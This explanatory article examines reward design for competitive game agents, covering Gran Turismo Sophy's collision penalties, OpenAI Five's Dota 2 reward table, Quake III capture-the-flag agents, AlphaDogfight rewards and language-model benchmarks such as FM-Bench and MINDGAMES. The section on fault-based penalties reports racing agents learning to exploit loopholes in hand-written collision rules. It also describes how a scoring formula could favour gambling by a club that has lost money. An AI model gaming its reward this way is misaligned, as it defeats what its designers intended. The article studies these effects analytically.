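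Unlike a shooting match, racing has rules that forbid some attacks. Human referees, called stewards, review collisions and decide whether to penalise a driver. The game then forces the penalised car to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones. A driver can therefore lose the race because of an unfair collision, so even a designer who cares only about the result has reason to discourage it. But the stewards judge each case in context, and they took no part in training. The game signalled only that two cars had touched, so the researchers had to write penalties that approximated the stewards' decisions.

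### Following instead of passing

The basic reward increased with the distance the agent advanced along the track and decreased when it left the track, hit a wall or lost grip. Within a day or two, the agent driving alone was faster than 95% of the human players in a reference set. But this reward was not enough in traffic. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett et al., 2022) reports that an agent behind a fast car learned to follow it, which earned large rewards without the risk of a crash.

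Suppose the agent is 10 metres behind an opponent and both are moving at 69 metres per second. A successful pass would put the agent 10 metres ahead ten seconds later, a gain of 20 metres over following. A failed pass would make it spin and stop for ten seconds, a loss of 690 metres. If the reward is one point per metre, trying to pass is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 690 / 710, or 97%, of the time.

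The researchers therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby opponents. If dᵢ is the distance by which opponent i is ahead of the agent (negative if the opponent is behind), the reward at each step is

R = Σ (dᵢ before the step − dᵢ after it),

counting only opponents up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind. The reward is symmetric, so the agent loses as much when an opponent gains a metre as it earns when it gains one itself. It cannot profit by repeatedly passing a car and dropping back, and it has a reason to defend its position.

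*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar reward, with three points for each metre gained on an opponent and one for each metre of track. Here, the successful pass in the example earns another 60 points. The failed pass loses about another 90, because the opponent moves from 10 to 40 metres ahead before it stops counting toward the reward. The break-even probability of success falls to 780 / 860, or 91%, so the agent can accept about three times as many failures.

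Wurman and colleagues tested the passing reward in races between two teams of four cars. Each race awards 39 points in total, from 10 for first place to 1 for last. Teams trained with the full method averaged 19.73 points against a slightly weaker version of Sophy, while those trained without the passing reward averaged 14.88.

No term in the finished reward depends on who wins the race. The researchers took winning into account when they chose which trained agents to enter.

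### A penalty for every collision

An agent rewarded only for overtaking has no reason to do it fairly. An earlier study, *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2021), combined a reward for overtaking with a penalty for hitting other cars and used one number to set the balance between them.

Sony AI's researchers first penalised their agent for every collision, whoever caused it. They then tested it against some of the best drivers at Polyphony Digital, which makes Gran Turismo. According to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), the agent sometimes braked too readily around opponents or let them through. A human who noticed this could have gained places by driving towards the agent.

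Sony AI attributes the caution partly to penalties for other drivers' mistakes. An agent penalized for collisions it didn't cause can reduce those penalties only by staying away from other cars. To show the effect, the researchers trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for the others to pass and then drove on alone.

With a passing reward like the one above, an agent loses a limited amount of reward by letting a car through, because the car stops counting once it is 40 metres ahead. A large enough collision penalty will always outweigh that loss.

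### Why penalties based on fault failed

The researchers next tried to penalise the agent only for collisions it caused. They considered training a classifier to decide which driver was to blame, but they had too few labelled examples. Instead, they wrote rules by hand, using those examples and conversations with stewards.

Every version of the rules left some collisions uncounted, and the agent learned to exploit them. Wurman and colleagues report that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive.

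Better rules did not solve the problem, because an agent in training learns to exploit the cases that the rules get wrong. A rule might assign blame correctly in 95 of 100 ordinary collisions. If the other five let the agent gain places without a penalty, training will make collisions like those more common.

Sony AI does not list the loopholes its agents found, but a penalty it adopted later shows how one could arise. This penalty, used on one track, covered collisions in a curve unless an opponent had hit the agent from behind. If it had been the only penalty, an agent could have braked sharply in front of a following car and let that car run into it without being penalized.

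### Three penalties in one week

Just over a week before a public match in July 2021, Sony AI tested its latest agents against Polyphony Digital's drivers. The agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked them too aggressively when they tried to pass. The drivers warned that the stewards would throw such agents out of the real event. (Peter Wurman, who led the project, later put the warning two weeks before the match, in Digital Trends' *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer*.)

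In the time left, the researchers changed the reward, trained new agents and tested them to select the best. The new reward added up three collision penalties.

| Penalty | When it applies | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Any contact | The agent touches another car, whoever is at fault | Fixed and small |
| Rear-end contact | The agent hits a car in front of it | Grows with the square of the difference in speed |
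| Unsporting contact, only at the Circuit de la Sarthe | The agent hits a car from behind or from the side on a straight, or collides in a curve without having been hit from behind | Fixed |

The small penalty for any contact closed the loopholes, because every collision now reduced the agent's reward. The other two penalties let the researchers punish clearer offences without increasing the penalty for blameless contact. They had tried a larger penalty for any contact at Sarthe, a very fast track, and it had made the agent very timid.

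The rear-end penalty uses the square of the speed difference, so doubling the difference quadruples the penalty. Lee and colleagues later deducted 6 points for any contact, plus half the squared speed difference for a collision. The total penalty is then 6 + 2 = 8 points at a difference of 2 metres per second, and 6 + 50 = 56 points at 10 metres per second. This makes the penalty for a light touch while passing minor, but ramming a slower car is rarely worth the points lost.

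The first agents had also been penalized for every contact, and they had been timid. Sony AI gives two reasons why the new agents could race with such a penalty. They had become better at driving close to other cars, thanks to larger networks, better training methods and more precise information about their opponents, and they had trained against better-chosen opponents. A penalty deters an agent more when the agent expects to incur it more often. Even a small penalty may discourage close racing if it ends in contact three times in ten, but the same penalty hardly matters if contact happens one time in a hundred.

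### Losing in July and winning in October

On 2 July 2021, four copies of Sophy raced four of the world's best Gran Turismo players on three tracks, with double points for the last race, at Sarthe. Sophy won the first two races and led 40–38. At Sarthe, the humans finished first, second, fifth and seventh and won the match 86–70. Stewards gave the agents two collision infractions and one warning, and the humans one infraction.

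Michael Spranger, then Sony AI's chief operating officer, told Digital Trends that the agents had lost because they were too timid. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces the hesitation to gaps in training rather than to the penalties the team had just introduced.

At Sarthe, the agents drove more slowly than they could whenever another car was visible far ahead. One of them set the fastest lap of the evening after it had spun and was driving alone. The researchers reproduced the problem by placing an opponent about 60 metres ahead, too far away to be a danger. They then found very few cases in the stored training data with a car 30 to 75 metres ahead. The agent had come to rely on a signal that some car was within 75 metres, and made too little use of that car's distance and speed.

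On the last lap, one agent passed Tomoaki Yamanaka, then braked as he retook the position. Its training opponents had been too slow to catch up once it was ahead, so it had little experience defending its position against a strong driver.

The researchers removed the misleading signal, added training situations with cars at those distances and trained the agent against stronger, well-behaved opponents. After an agent spun while switching between two networks, one for driving alone and one for traffic, they replaced both with a single larger network. Wurman and colleagues also mention small changes to the rewards.

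The same players returned on 21 October. Sophy took the first two places in every race and won 104–52. At Sarthe, the race with the most incidents, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact, and the humans received one penalty and two warnings. Sophy's penalties did not rise much from the earlier event, but the counts are too small and the two sets of races too different to show whether it had become a cleaner driver.

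At Sarthe, all eight cars accelerated from a standstill into a tight sequence of bends, where contact with human drivers was common. The researchers tried many reward variations to find an agent for the start that test drivers would accept and that did not give up too many places. They used it for the first 2,100 metres, then switched to a slightly more competitive one. The Sophy car that started in front still collided with a human in the first bends and fell to last place, before recovering to win. In a friendly rematch right after, the more cautious starting agent drove the whole race with similar results, so the switch may not have mattered much.

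Sophy still sometimes chooses a poor moment to pass. Wurman and colleagues note that it passes at the first opportunity on a straight, which can leave the opponent enough road to pass back. It also fights to pass cars that are about to serve a penalty, whereas a strategic human might wait and pass them easily.

One possible reason is discounting. Sophy acts ten times a second, and its discount factor is 0.9896 per step. A reward ten seconds away therefore counts for about 35% of its value. A reward a minute away counts for about 0.2%, so the agent has almost no incentive during training to wait that long for an easier pass.

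### Removing penalties and changing opponents

Wurman and colleagues then tested parts of the October design separately by training agents with one element changed. They raced four copies of each agent against four copies of the October Sophy in ten seven-lap races at Sarthe. For each agent they recorded the average team score, where 19.5 is a tie, and the number of "questionable collisions", a rough estimate of contact that stewards might punish.

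Sony AI removed the penalty for any contact in one experiment and all the collision penalties in another. The agents became notably more aggressive as penalties were removed, and test drivers and stewards judged all the altered agents much too unsportsmanlike. The first experiment kept the fault-based penalties, so its result supports Sony AI's account that selective penalties were not enough on their own.

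A second experiment kept the reward the same and changed the training opponents. The researchers trained five agents from scratch under each condition.

| Training opponents | Result against the October Sophy |
|---|---|
| The game's built-in drivers only | Middling scores and many questionable collisions |
| Earlier agents prone to causing accidents | Weak scores, because the agents avoided other cars |
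| A mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents | The best scores and the fewest questionable collisions |

Aggressive opponents produced a timid agent because training among reckless drivers taught it that being near another car often ends in a collision. The agent is penalized for a collision whoever caused it. Suppose a clean pass earns 40 points and a collision loses 100. Against careful drivers, one attempt in ten ends in contact, so trying to pass earns an average of 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 100 = 26 points. Against reckless drivers, four attempts in ten end in contact, and the average falls to 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 100 = −16. Staying back is then the right choice in training, but the agent keeps doing it against better-behaved opponents, where it loses places for no benefit.

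Sony AI compares this to "learned helplessness", a term from psychology for giving up after repeated harm that one could not prevent.

The agents that trained only against the built-in drivers had the opposite problem. They misjudged how other cars would move and ran into them, because the built-in drivers behave too uniformly to prepare an agent for anyone else. Similarly, the 2025 Generals.io agent probably attacked too often because its training opponents defended badly.

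Training only against copies of the current agent would not have solved this either. A human may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would. An agent that has followed only copies of itself will not be prepared for this, and the stewards may penalise it for hitting the car in front. Wurman and colleagues point out that in chess and Go, one player's mistake does not earn the other a penalty.

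### How far one team's record can be trusted

The experiments that changed the penalties or the opponents are the strongest evidence, because each compares agents that differ in one respect. Both changes affected how aggressively this agent drove. However, the experiments involved few agents, and their measure of bad driving only approximates what stewards would decide.

The two matches support much weaker conclusions. Between July and October, the network, inputs, training situations, opponents and rewards all changed, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the improvement. Each match had only three races, and both involved the same four human drivers. The record of the matches also comes from the company that built the agent.

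The selection process makes the rewards still harder to judge. Training produced thousands of saved agents, which the researchers filtered by lap time, collisions and time off the track. A committee then reviewed scores and videos, matched the best candidates against one another and sent the finalists to race against test drivers. Rewards that seem well balanced based on the final agent may also have produced many reckless or timid agents that the committee rejected. Another team that copied the penalties but skipped this process might get a worse agent.

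### What Sony AI has reported since

Sony released Sophy in Gran Turismo 7 for a limited time in February 2023 and made it a permanent feature that November. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) says the latest version, 3.0, arrived in December 2025. It calls sportsmanship the project's hardest problem but gives no figures for collisions with ordinary players, so the commercial release does not show how well the balance between recklessness and timidity holds outside exhibition races.

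Later research in Gran Turismo 7 examines the trade-off more directly. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) collected comparisons between recorded races, marking which drive was more aggressive or more timid. A program then found the reward weights that best fitted those comparisons. The researchers trained agents with these weights and tested them at Sarthe in 552 cars, starting last against 19 built-in drivers.

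| Agent | Overtaking weight | Collision weight | Result compared with the default agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Aggressive | 2.7 | Near 0 | More collisions and more trips off the track, with no significant gain in overtaking attempts or final place |
| Timid | 0 | 2.4 | Fewer collisions, trips off the track and overtaking attempts, and a worse final place |

The aggressive agents still finished ahead of the timid ones, but their extra risks gave them no measurable advantage over the default. Muslimani and colleagues suggest that spins after heavy contact and slow driving on grass or gravel cancelled out any gains.

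Two features of the design limit that conclusion. Both weights changed at once, so the results do not separate the effect of a large overtaking reward from that of a missing collision penalty. The researchers also tested the saved agents that best showed the intended style, for instance those with the most collisions. They selected the default agents by the same rule in each comparison, but selecting the best finishers might have found aggressive agents that did better.

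Agents trained with similar penalties can make different amounts of contact. At Sarthe, Lee and colleagues' agent, which sees the road through a camera view, usually finished further ahead of the built-in drivers than a human champion did, but it spent more time touching other cars than either the champion or a version of Sophy. Lee and colleagues think Sophy avoided more collisions at the crowded first corner because it received its opponents' exact positions. An agent that judges gaps poorly will hit more cars than an equally cautious agent that judges them well.

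In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model, GPT-4o, write the reward from a request to win races while driving fairly. To evaluate the trained agents, they limited the time an agent could spend in contact with other cars or off the track, basing the limits on the worst of five Sophy agents. An agent that exceeded a limit counted as finishing last, so it could not make up for bad driving by gaining places. The limits applied only to evaluation, and training still used ordinary rewards and penalties.

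When a person commented on the best agent after each round of reward writing, all ten runs produced an agent within the limits, and three finished better on average than Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of the ten runs stayed within the limits. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might need less help, but in this experiment the rewards still needed a person to watch the driving and say what was wrong with it, much as Polyphony Digital's drivers had done in 2021.

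## Event rewards in Dota 2, Quake III and simulated air combat

OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team strategy game Dota 2 in April 2019. Its developers drew up a list of event rewards at the start of the project, based on their own knowledge of the game. They later made only minor changes, whereas Sony AI was still changing its agent's reward in the last days before a match. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives the full list of OpenAI Five's rewards, which includes a penalty for killing an opponent.

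### The reward table for Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete, and each player controls one hero. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the other team's base. Heroes grow stronger by collecting gold and experience. A game lasts about 45 minutes.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Damage to the ancient | 5 × share of its health | Every hero on the team |
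| Destroying a tower (four tiers) | 2.25, 3, 4.5 and 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks / a shrine | 6 / 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Unlocking stronger computer-controlled troops | 4 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Losing the courier, which carries items | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Gold gained / spent | 0.006 / 0.0006 per unit | The hero |
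| Experience gained | 0.002 per point | The hero |
| Change in health | 2 × change in a health score from 0 to 1 | The hero |
| Change in mana, which powers abilities | 0.75 × share of the maximum | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Landing the final blow on a minor unit | −0.16 | The hero |
| Denying the enemy such a blow | 0.15 | The hero |
| Leaving an assigned area of the map | −0.15 per second | The hero |

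A kill still earns a positive reward overall despite the −0.6, because it also brings gold and experience. The designers thought these alone would reward it too highly. For example, a kill that brings 250 gold and 300 experience points earns 250 × 0.006 + 300 × 0.002 = 2.1, which the offset lowers to 1.5. Likewise, the −0.16 for a final blow leaves a reward of about 0.4. Judging how strongly a reward table encourages killing therefore requires adding up everything a kill earns.

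The training program then subtracts the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. Suppose a hero kills an opponent and is immediately killed by another. Each kill adds 1.5 to a hero's reward and each death takes away 1, so without the subtraction both teams would gain 0.5 from the exchange (ignoring the rewards for health), just as both fighters in FightLadder gain from trading blows when λ is 3. With the subtraction, each team gains zero.

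The hero who made the exchange can still profit. It keeps 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, while each of its four teammates loses 0.1. A parameter called team spirit, τ, controls how much of their rewards the heroes share. If a hero earns ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄.

At τ = 1, the heroes share all rewards equally, and the exchange is worth zero to each of them. Team spirit also makes a kill less important relative to winning. With the subtraction, each hero gets 5 for a win and −5 for a loss, a difference of 10. A kill with no death in return earns the killer 1.7 at τ = 0 and 0.5 at τ = 1.

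Berner and colleagues raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. In short tests, beginner agents improved fastest at τ = 0 and somewhat stronger agents at 0.5. Low values help early on because they make it easier to learn which of a hero's own actions earned a reward.

The third adjustment multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. A kill worth 1.5 at the start is worth 0.54 after 20 minutes and about 0.15 after 45. Heroes become much more powerful as a game goes on, so without this adjustment later events would produce most of the reward and the agent would neglect the early game.

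Discounting reduces the weight of the reward for winning. OpenAI Five's discount horizon, roughly how far ahead rewards still matter, rose from 60 to 840 seconds over the project. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win ten minutes away counts for about 4% of its value. The 10-point gap between winning and losing then shrinks to less than 0.4, so an early kill can outweigh the result of the game. At 840 seconds, the win counts for about 49%. When Berner and colleagues continued training an agent that had started with a 180-second horizon, longer horizons raised its win rate, though by less and less as the horizon grew.

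### How OpenAI Five fought, and what the tests showed

Early in training, OpenAI Five favoured large group fights over gathering resources. It won in under 20 minutes if it gained an early advantage, but if its opponents avoided the early fights, it fell behind, could not recover and often lost after more than 45 minutes. At one stage all five heroes stayed together and fought anyone who approached, which earned more reward in the short term but gave up the resources elsewhere on the map. To stop this, the designers added the penalty for leaving an assigned area, but it made little difference in a later test.

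The final agent still relied on group fights, but it kept attacking when it was well ahead and gathered resources when it was behind. A Dota team that falls behind early still has time to catch up, so it does not need to take big risks.

The agent also attacked with badly wounded heroes when human players would have been cautious, and seemed to judge well when the risk was worth taking. These attacks risked large penalties. Losing the last quarter of a hero's health subtracts 0.93 points from the reward, nearly four times as much as losing the first quarter, and dying subtracts another point. Berner and colleagues say that the rewards probably influenced the agent's style, but that the style is hard to analyse rigorously.

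OpenAI also trained a smaller agent with the win-only reward. It learned much more slowly than the agent with event rewards but reached 155 on TrueSkill, a rating system in which a gap of about 8 points corresponds to an 80% win rate. A hand-written program scored about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the champions scored 254. The win-only agent seemed weaker early in games but had learned to coordinate fights late in them.

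Because this test removed all the event rewards at once and also lengthened the discount horizon to an hour, it cannot show whether any single term, such as the offset for kills, made the agent more or less aggressive.

The team discovered by accident that the event rewards did not correspond exactly to winning. While investigating a fault, a team member set 128 of the agent's learned parameters to zero, and the new version won about 55% of games against the old one. Its total shaped reward was about the same, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had not produced the improvement.

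The designers modelled the rewards loosely on potential-based shaping but note that its guarantees do not apply. For example, a hero keeps the reward for gold even if it later loses the gold.

Later work has weakened the case that a complex strategy game needs a list of event rewards. Straka and colleagues trained their 2026 Generals.io agent only on wins and losses, and they contrast it with OpenAI Five, which used hand-designed rewards and a pool of past opponents. But they also describe Generals.io as simple enough to train an agent on a single GPU, so their result does not show that an agent could learn Dota 2 equally well without event rewards.

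### Letting wins choose the event rewards in Quake III

Researchers at DeepMind used match results to adjust the weights of events, rather than relying on designers to set them. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play capture the flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can "tag" an opponent, who drops any flag they are carrying and returns to their base after a delay.

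Quake III's standard capture-the-flag scoring gives a player 6 points for capturing a flag and 5 when a teammate captures one. Tagging a flag carrier earns 2 points. Tagging any other opponent, picking up a flag or returning one earns 1 point. Players lose no points when they are tagged or when the other team captures a flag. Six 1-point tags therefore earn as much as a capture, however often the player is tagged in return.

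Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents together and gave each its own weights for 13 events. They decided which events earned rewards and which incurred penalties, then drew the weights' starting sizes at random between 0.1 and 10. Each agent used reinforcement learning to maximise its own weighted total.

A second process selected agents by their ability to win. It periodically compared two agents' estimated chances of winning and could replace the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one, including its network, event weights and training settings. Each copied event weight or setting then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, and the new agent played 1,000 games before any further change. Event weights that encouraged reckless play could therefore persist only if the agents using them kept winning.

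Early in training, the Quake III agents had a large reward for picking up the enemy flag. That reward later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both roughly doubled. The agents also defended their home base more often towards the end of training. Selection for winning thus increased a reward for attacking, but it also increased a penalty for failing to protect the flag.

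Agents trained by self-play and rewarded only for the final result learned nothing, and those rewarded with the standard points levelled off well below the best agents. The clearest test of the evolved weights compares two groups that trained in a population with the same kind of network, one using the standard points and the other evolving its own weights. When Jaderberg and colleagues later had pairs of agents collect flags with no opponents, the first group averaged 14 flags per match and the second 23. Agents that evolved their weights and had a more elaborate network averaged 37.

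This test had no opponents, so it measured navigation and cooperation but not judgement about when to attack. The comparison also does not isolate the benefit of evolution, because the evolved weights began with penalties for being tagged and for conceding captures, while the standard points have no penalties. A fixed list with sensible penalties might have achieved some of the same gain.

These agents beat the other agents, but people could still learn to beat them. Two professional game testers practised against a fixed pair of them on a single map. After six hours, they could win consistently by mapping the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them. On maps that changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time.

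Automatic reward design has since moved beyond adjusting a fixed list of weights, as when GPT-4o wrote whole reward functions for Gran Turismo.

### Head-on attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, organised the contest to build trust in AI for air combat. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and the rewards used to train Lockheed Martin's entry, which came second.

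Each fight was one against one and lasted up to 300 seconds. A program did damage while its opponent was inside a 2-degree-wide cone ahead of the program's aircraft, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second fell steadily from 1 at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or if it flew below 1,000 feet. If time ran out, the fight was a draw.

Heron Systems won the final in August 2020. Its agent then beat an operational F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", in five straight dogfights, according to DARPA (2020). Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* reports that the agent often scored gun hits in the first merge, when the two aircraft met. Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) likens the computer contests to "playing chicken" with enemy jets. Lockheed Martin's agent also took head-on shots and beat a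 graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0.

### What the rules made cheap

In a head-on attack, both aircraft can fire, so the one that aims better has the advantage. The simulation made aiming easier by giving each program the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft. Aviation Today (2020) notes that pilots never have such perfect information in actual combat. It also reports that an Air Force weapons-school graduate who co-hosted the event called the Heron agent's aim "superhuman" but cautioned that the simulation was far from real F-16 training.

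The rules also limited the consequences of losing an exchange, since a program lost only that round and started the next in a new aircraft. Pope and colleagues do not describe collision as a way to lose, although real aircraft flying straight at each other would risk one.

Suppose a head-on attack wins 80% of fights and loses 20%, while manoeuvring for a position behind the opponent wins 60%, loses 5% and draws the rest. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the head-on attack is worth 0.60 and manoeuvring 0.55. If losing an aircraft counts three times as much as shooting one down, the values become 0.20 and 0.45. Manoeuvring is better whenever a loss counts for more than 1.33 times as much as a win. An agent can therefore be right to attack head-on in the simulation even if the same attack would be too risky in a real fight, where losing an aircraft matters more.

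This matters because the trials prepared for a larger DARPA programme that later included a live exercise with full-size planes.

### What Lockheed Martin's rewards encouraged

Lockheed Martin's agent consisted of three separately trained policies and a fourth network that chose among them ten times a second. All three policies earned points for having the opponent in their sights and lost points for being in the opponent's sights or flying too low. They differed mainly in their other rewards.

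| Policy | What its reward favoured |
|---|---|
| Control zone | Getting behind the opponent and staying there, without overshooting |
| Aggressive shooter | Pointing the nose at the opponent from any direction, with more points for close shots |
| Conservative shooter | Pointing the nose at the opponent from any direction, with equal points for close and distant shots |

Pope and colleagues explain that the two shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on, because their rewards did not depend on being behind the opponent. The control-zone policy flew under the same rules but tried to get behind the opponent, which suggests that the reward influenced the direction of attack. But the shooters also trained almost entirely from positions where one aircraft already had the other in its sights, which may have encouraged them to shoot early.

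Even the "aggressive" reward undervalued close shots compared with the damage rules. A hit from 1,200 feet did six times as much damage as one from 2,700 feet, but by the published formulas it earned the aggressive shooter only about 1.7 times as many points and earned the conservative shooter no extra points.

In the air combat simulation, a head-on attack would lose an agent more points than it earned if both aircraft aimed equally well. The agent lost points for being in its opponent's sights from about 4,100 feet down to 400, but earned points for its own aim only between about 2,900 and 1,000 feet. Head-on attacks earned more points than they lost when the agent aimed better than its opponent, and the simulation's perfect information helped make that possible.

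Pope and colleagues also tried different rewards for the network that chose between the policies. They tested each version in 100 fights against each of three earlier agents. Adding up the results gives the following totals.

| Reward for choosing between policies | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming at the opponent and avoiding its aim | 150 | 59 | 91 |
| The same, plus penalties for pointing the nose away from the opponent and for flying low (the version entered in the final) | 191 | 57 | 52 |

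The version rewarded only for gunnery lost about as often as the other, so it was not more reckless, but it won less and drew more. The extra penalties therefore seem to have helped the agent finish fights. Pope and colleagues tested only one agent with the gunnery-only reward and six with the fuller reward, including the one in the table. All six won more fights than the gunnery-only agent, winning between 176 and 191 each. However, each of the six also differed from that agent in its underlying policies or in the mix of starting positions used in training, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

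## What benchmarks of language-model agents score: interim standings, points and prices per action

Unlike the agents in the last two sections, most language models are already trained before they enter a benchmark, so it matters whether anyone tells them the scoring rule.

### Leading the league while losing money

In *FM-Bench*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had language models manage football clubs for 20 simulated years. In the Arena, their contest between models, 15 models and a simple scripted manager each ran a club in the same 16-club league, starting with equal budgets. The managers traded players, agreed contracts, picked teams and answered to a board that could dismiss them. Each decision point opened a new conversation, so a model could keep its plans only by writing them in a notebook.

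Google's Gemini 3 Flash led the league after five years but finished 13th in the final ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with only four of the 20 league titles. This could happen because the ranking uses a composite score instead of league position. The score adds three terms:

- honours: 18 ln(1 + H / 60)
- value added: 10 ln(1 + V / 40)
- squad value: 6 ln(1 + M / 80)

H is the total of honours points minus penalties. A title earns 100 points, and finishing second, third or fourth earns 20. V is the growth in the club's net worth after inflation, and M is the value of its players, both in millions of the game's currency and averaged over the last three seasons. If the club has lost value, the second term uses the size of the loss and lowers the score. After a bankruptcy or a dismissal, a manager can restart up to three times, but each failure multiplies the score by 0.8.

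Wang and colleagues wanted every season to count, so that a manager could neither neglect the early years nor make up for them at the end. The logarithms stop any one term from dominating. For example, a first title adds 17.7 points, a second 8.7 and a third 5.9. The squad term makes it harder to win by selling players and keeping the cash, and cash above three years' wages counts at only 30% of its value.

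| | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| League position, year 5 | 1st | 2nd |
| Net worth, year 5 | −6 million | 326 million |
| Composite score, year 5 | 12.7 | 47.4 |
| League position, year 20 | 4th | 3rd |
| Net worth, year 20 | 107 million | 507 million |
| Composite score, year 20 | 15.8 | 76.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash was 13th of the 15 models on the composite score at year 5 and still 13th at years 10, 15 and 20, so it did not really fall from first to 13th. At year 5, every other model's club was worth at least 192 million. Gemini 3 Flash's board dismissed it twice late in the run, but the dismissals don't explain its place. If the two dismissals multiplied its whole score by 0.64, it would have had about 24.6 points without them, still behind the 28.4 of the model in 12th.

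The final score also followed league results more closely than the winner's four titles suggest. Claude Fable 5 had 620 honours points, the most of any model, which corresponds to four titles and eleven other top-four finishes. Wang and colleagues say that the accumulation of assets decided the winner, but about 44 of Claude Fable 5's 76 points came from honours. Assets did account for somewhat over half of its 14-point lead over the runner-up. A single year's table was a poor guide to the final ranking, but the model with the best league record over 20 years also won overall.

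An early composite score can also be a poor guide to a model's final rank. In separate 20-year runs, each model managed a club against 15 scripted opponents. In one of the simulated worlds, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest composite score at years 5 and 10 but finished 12th. The order of the models at year 5 had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with the final order, compared with 0.78 at year 15.

### Did the early leader gamble or plan badly?

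Wang and colleagues attribute the difference in the models' results to planning. They read the action logs and notebooks of three models and found that Claude Fable 5 kept revising one long-term plan, while Gemini 3 Flash started over at each crisis. Claude Fable 5, the winner, took 1,315 actions, including 91 transfer offers, and Gemini 3 Flash took 2,642, including 452 offers.

A more active model does not necessarily take more risk, though, and they give no measure of the risks each model took, such as how close a purchase brought the club to bankruptcy. One hint comes from the runs against scripted clubs, where Gemini 3 Flash held less idle cash than any other model, 46% of its net worth at the end of an average season against a median of 90%. In those runs, models that kept less cash tended to score higher. But keeping little cash leaves a club less to fall back on after a bad season,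 which may have hurt more in the Arena, where rivals could bid players away from a successful club. Bad planning, however, would also make a club run out of money.

Repeating the Arena many times would help distinguish between the two explanations. If Gemini 3 Flash was gambling, its clubs should sometimes do extremely well, whereas a bad plan should fail nearly every time. Wang and colleagues ran the Arena once and warn readers to treat small differences in its scores as ties.

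The formula favours gambling by a club that has lost money. Suppose a club is worth 120 million less than at the start, which takes 13.9 points off its score, and it can make a deal that either recovers the whole loss or loses another 120 million. Because the formula uses a logarithm, a loss of 240 million takes off only 19.5 points. Ignoring the risk of dismissal, the deal therefore raises the expected score if its chance of success is above 29%, although it makes money on average only above 50%. Gemini 3 Flash was in roughly this position at year 5. Its honours alone were worth 21.7 points but its total score was 12.7, so its financial losses must have taken off at least 9 points.

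This incentive could have affected a model's play only if the model knew the formula, and Wang and colleagues do not say whether the models saw it. At least one model, Claude Opus 4.8, knew part of it. In year 19 it wrote in its notebook that its cash reserves counted at a discount and that it should spend them on young players, but it still finished with about 2,100 million in reserve.

Simulated businesses and markets could test the same things, but many lack competition between agents or a record of the risks they took. Wang and colleagues describe StockBench, which replays real markets, so the agents' trades never affect prices, and CoffeeBench, which tests one model at a time against fixed agents. Vending-Bench Arena puts three models in one vending market, but its developer, Andon Labs, has published only a leaderboard and blog posts about it. Readers cannot tell from a closing balance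 whether the richest agent ran a sound business or won a bet that would usually have bankrupted it.

### When a win-only rating measures other players' mistakes

A benchmark that scores only wins does not have to weigh trophies against money, but it can still reward the wrong thing if many games end because a player broke the rules. Wang, Thöni, Kempinski and colleagues (2026), in *MINDGAMES*, examined this in a competition with 944 language-model agents from 76 teams and 29,571 recorded games. Each game gave +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no intermediate rewards. The agents were told how to win in the opening prompt. The organisers rated the agents with TrueSkill, the system that OpenAI used for its Dota 2 agents.

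The four games handled invalid moves very differently. The error rates below are the share of final-stage games in which at least one player made an error.

| Game | What happens after an invalid move | Games with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma with three players | The program plays "cooperate" instead | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto: two players divide 20 units among three fields | A second invalid move in a row loses the game | 8.5% |
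| Codenames: teams find their words from one-word clues | An illegal clue ends the game | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia: villagers try to identify hidden enemies | A second invalid vote in a row eliminates the player; the program corrects some other errors | 50.3% |

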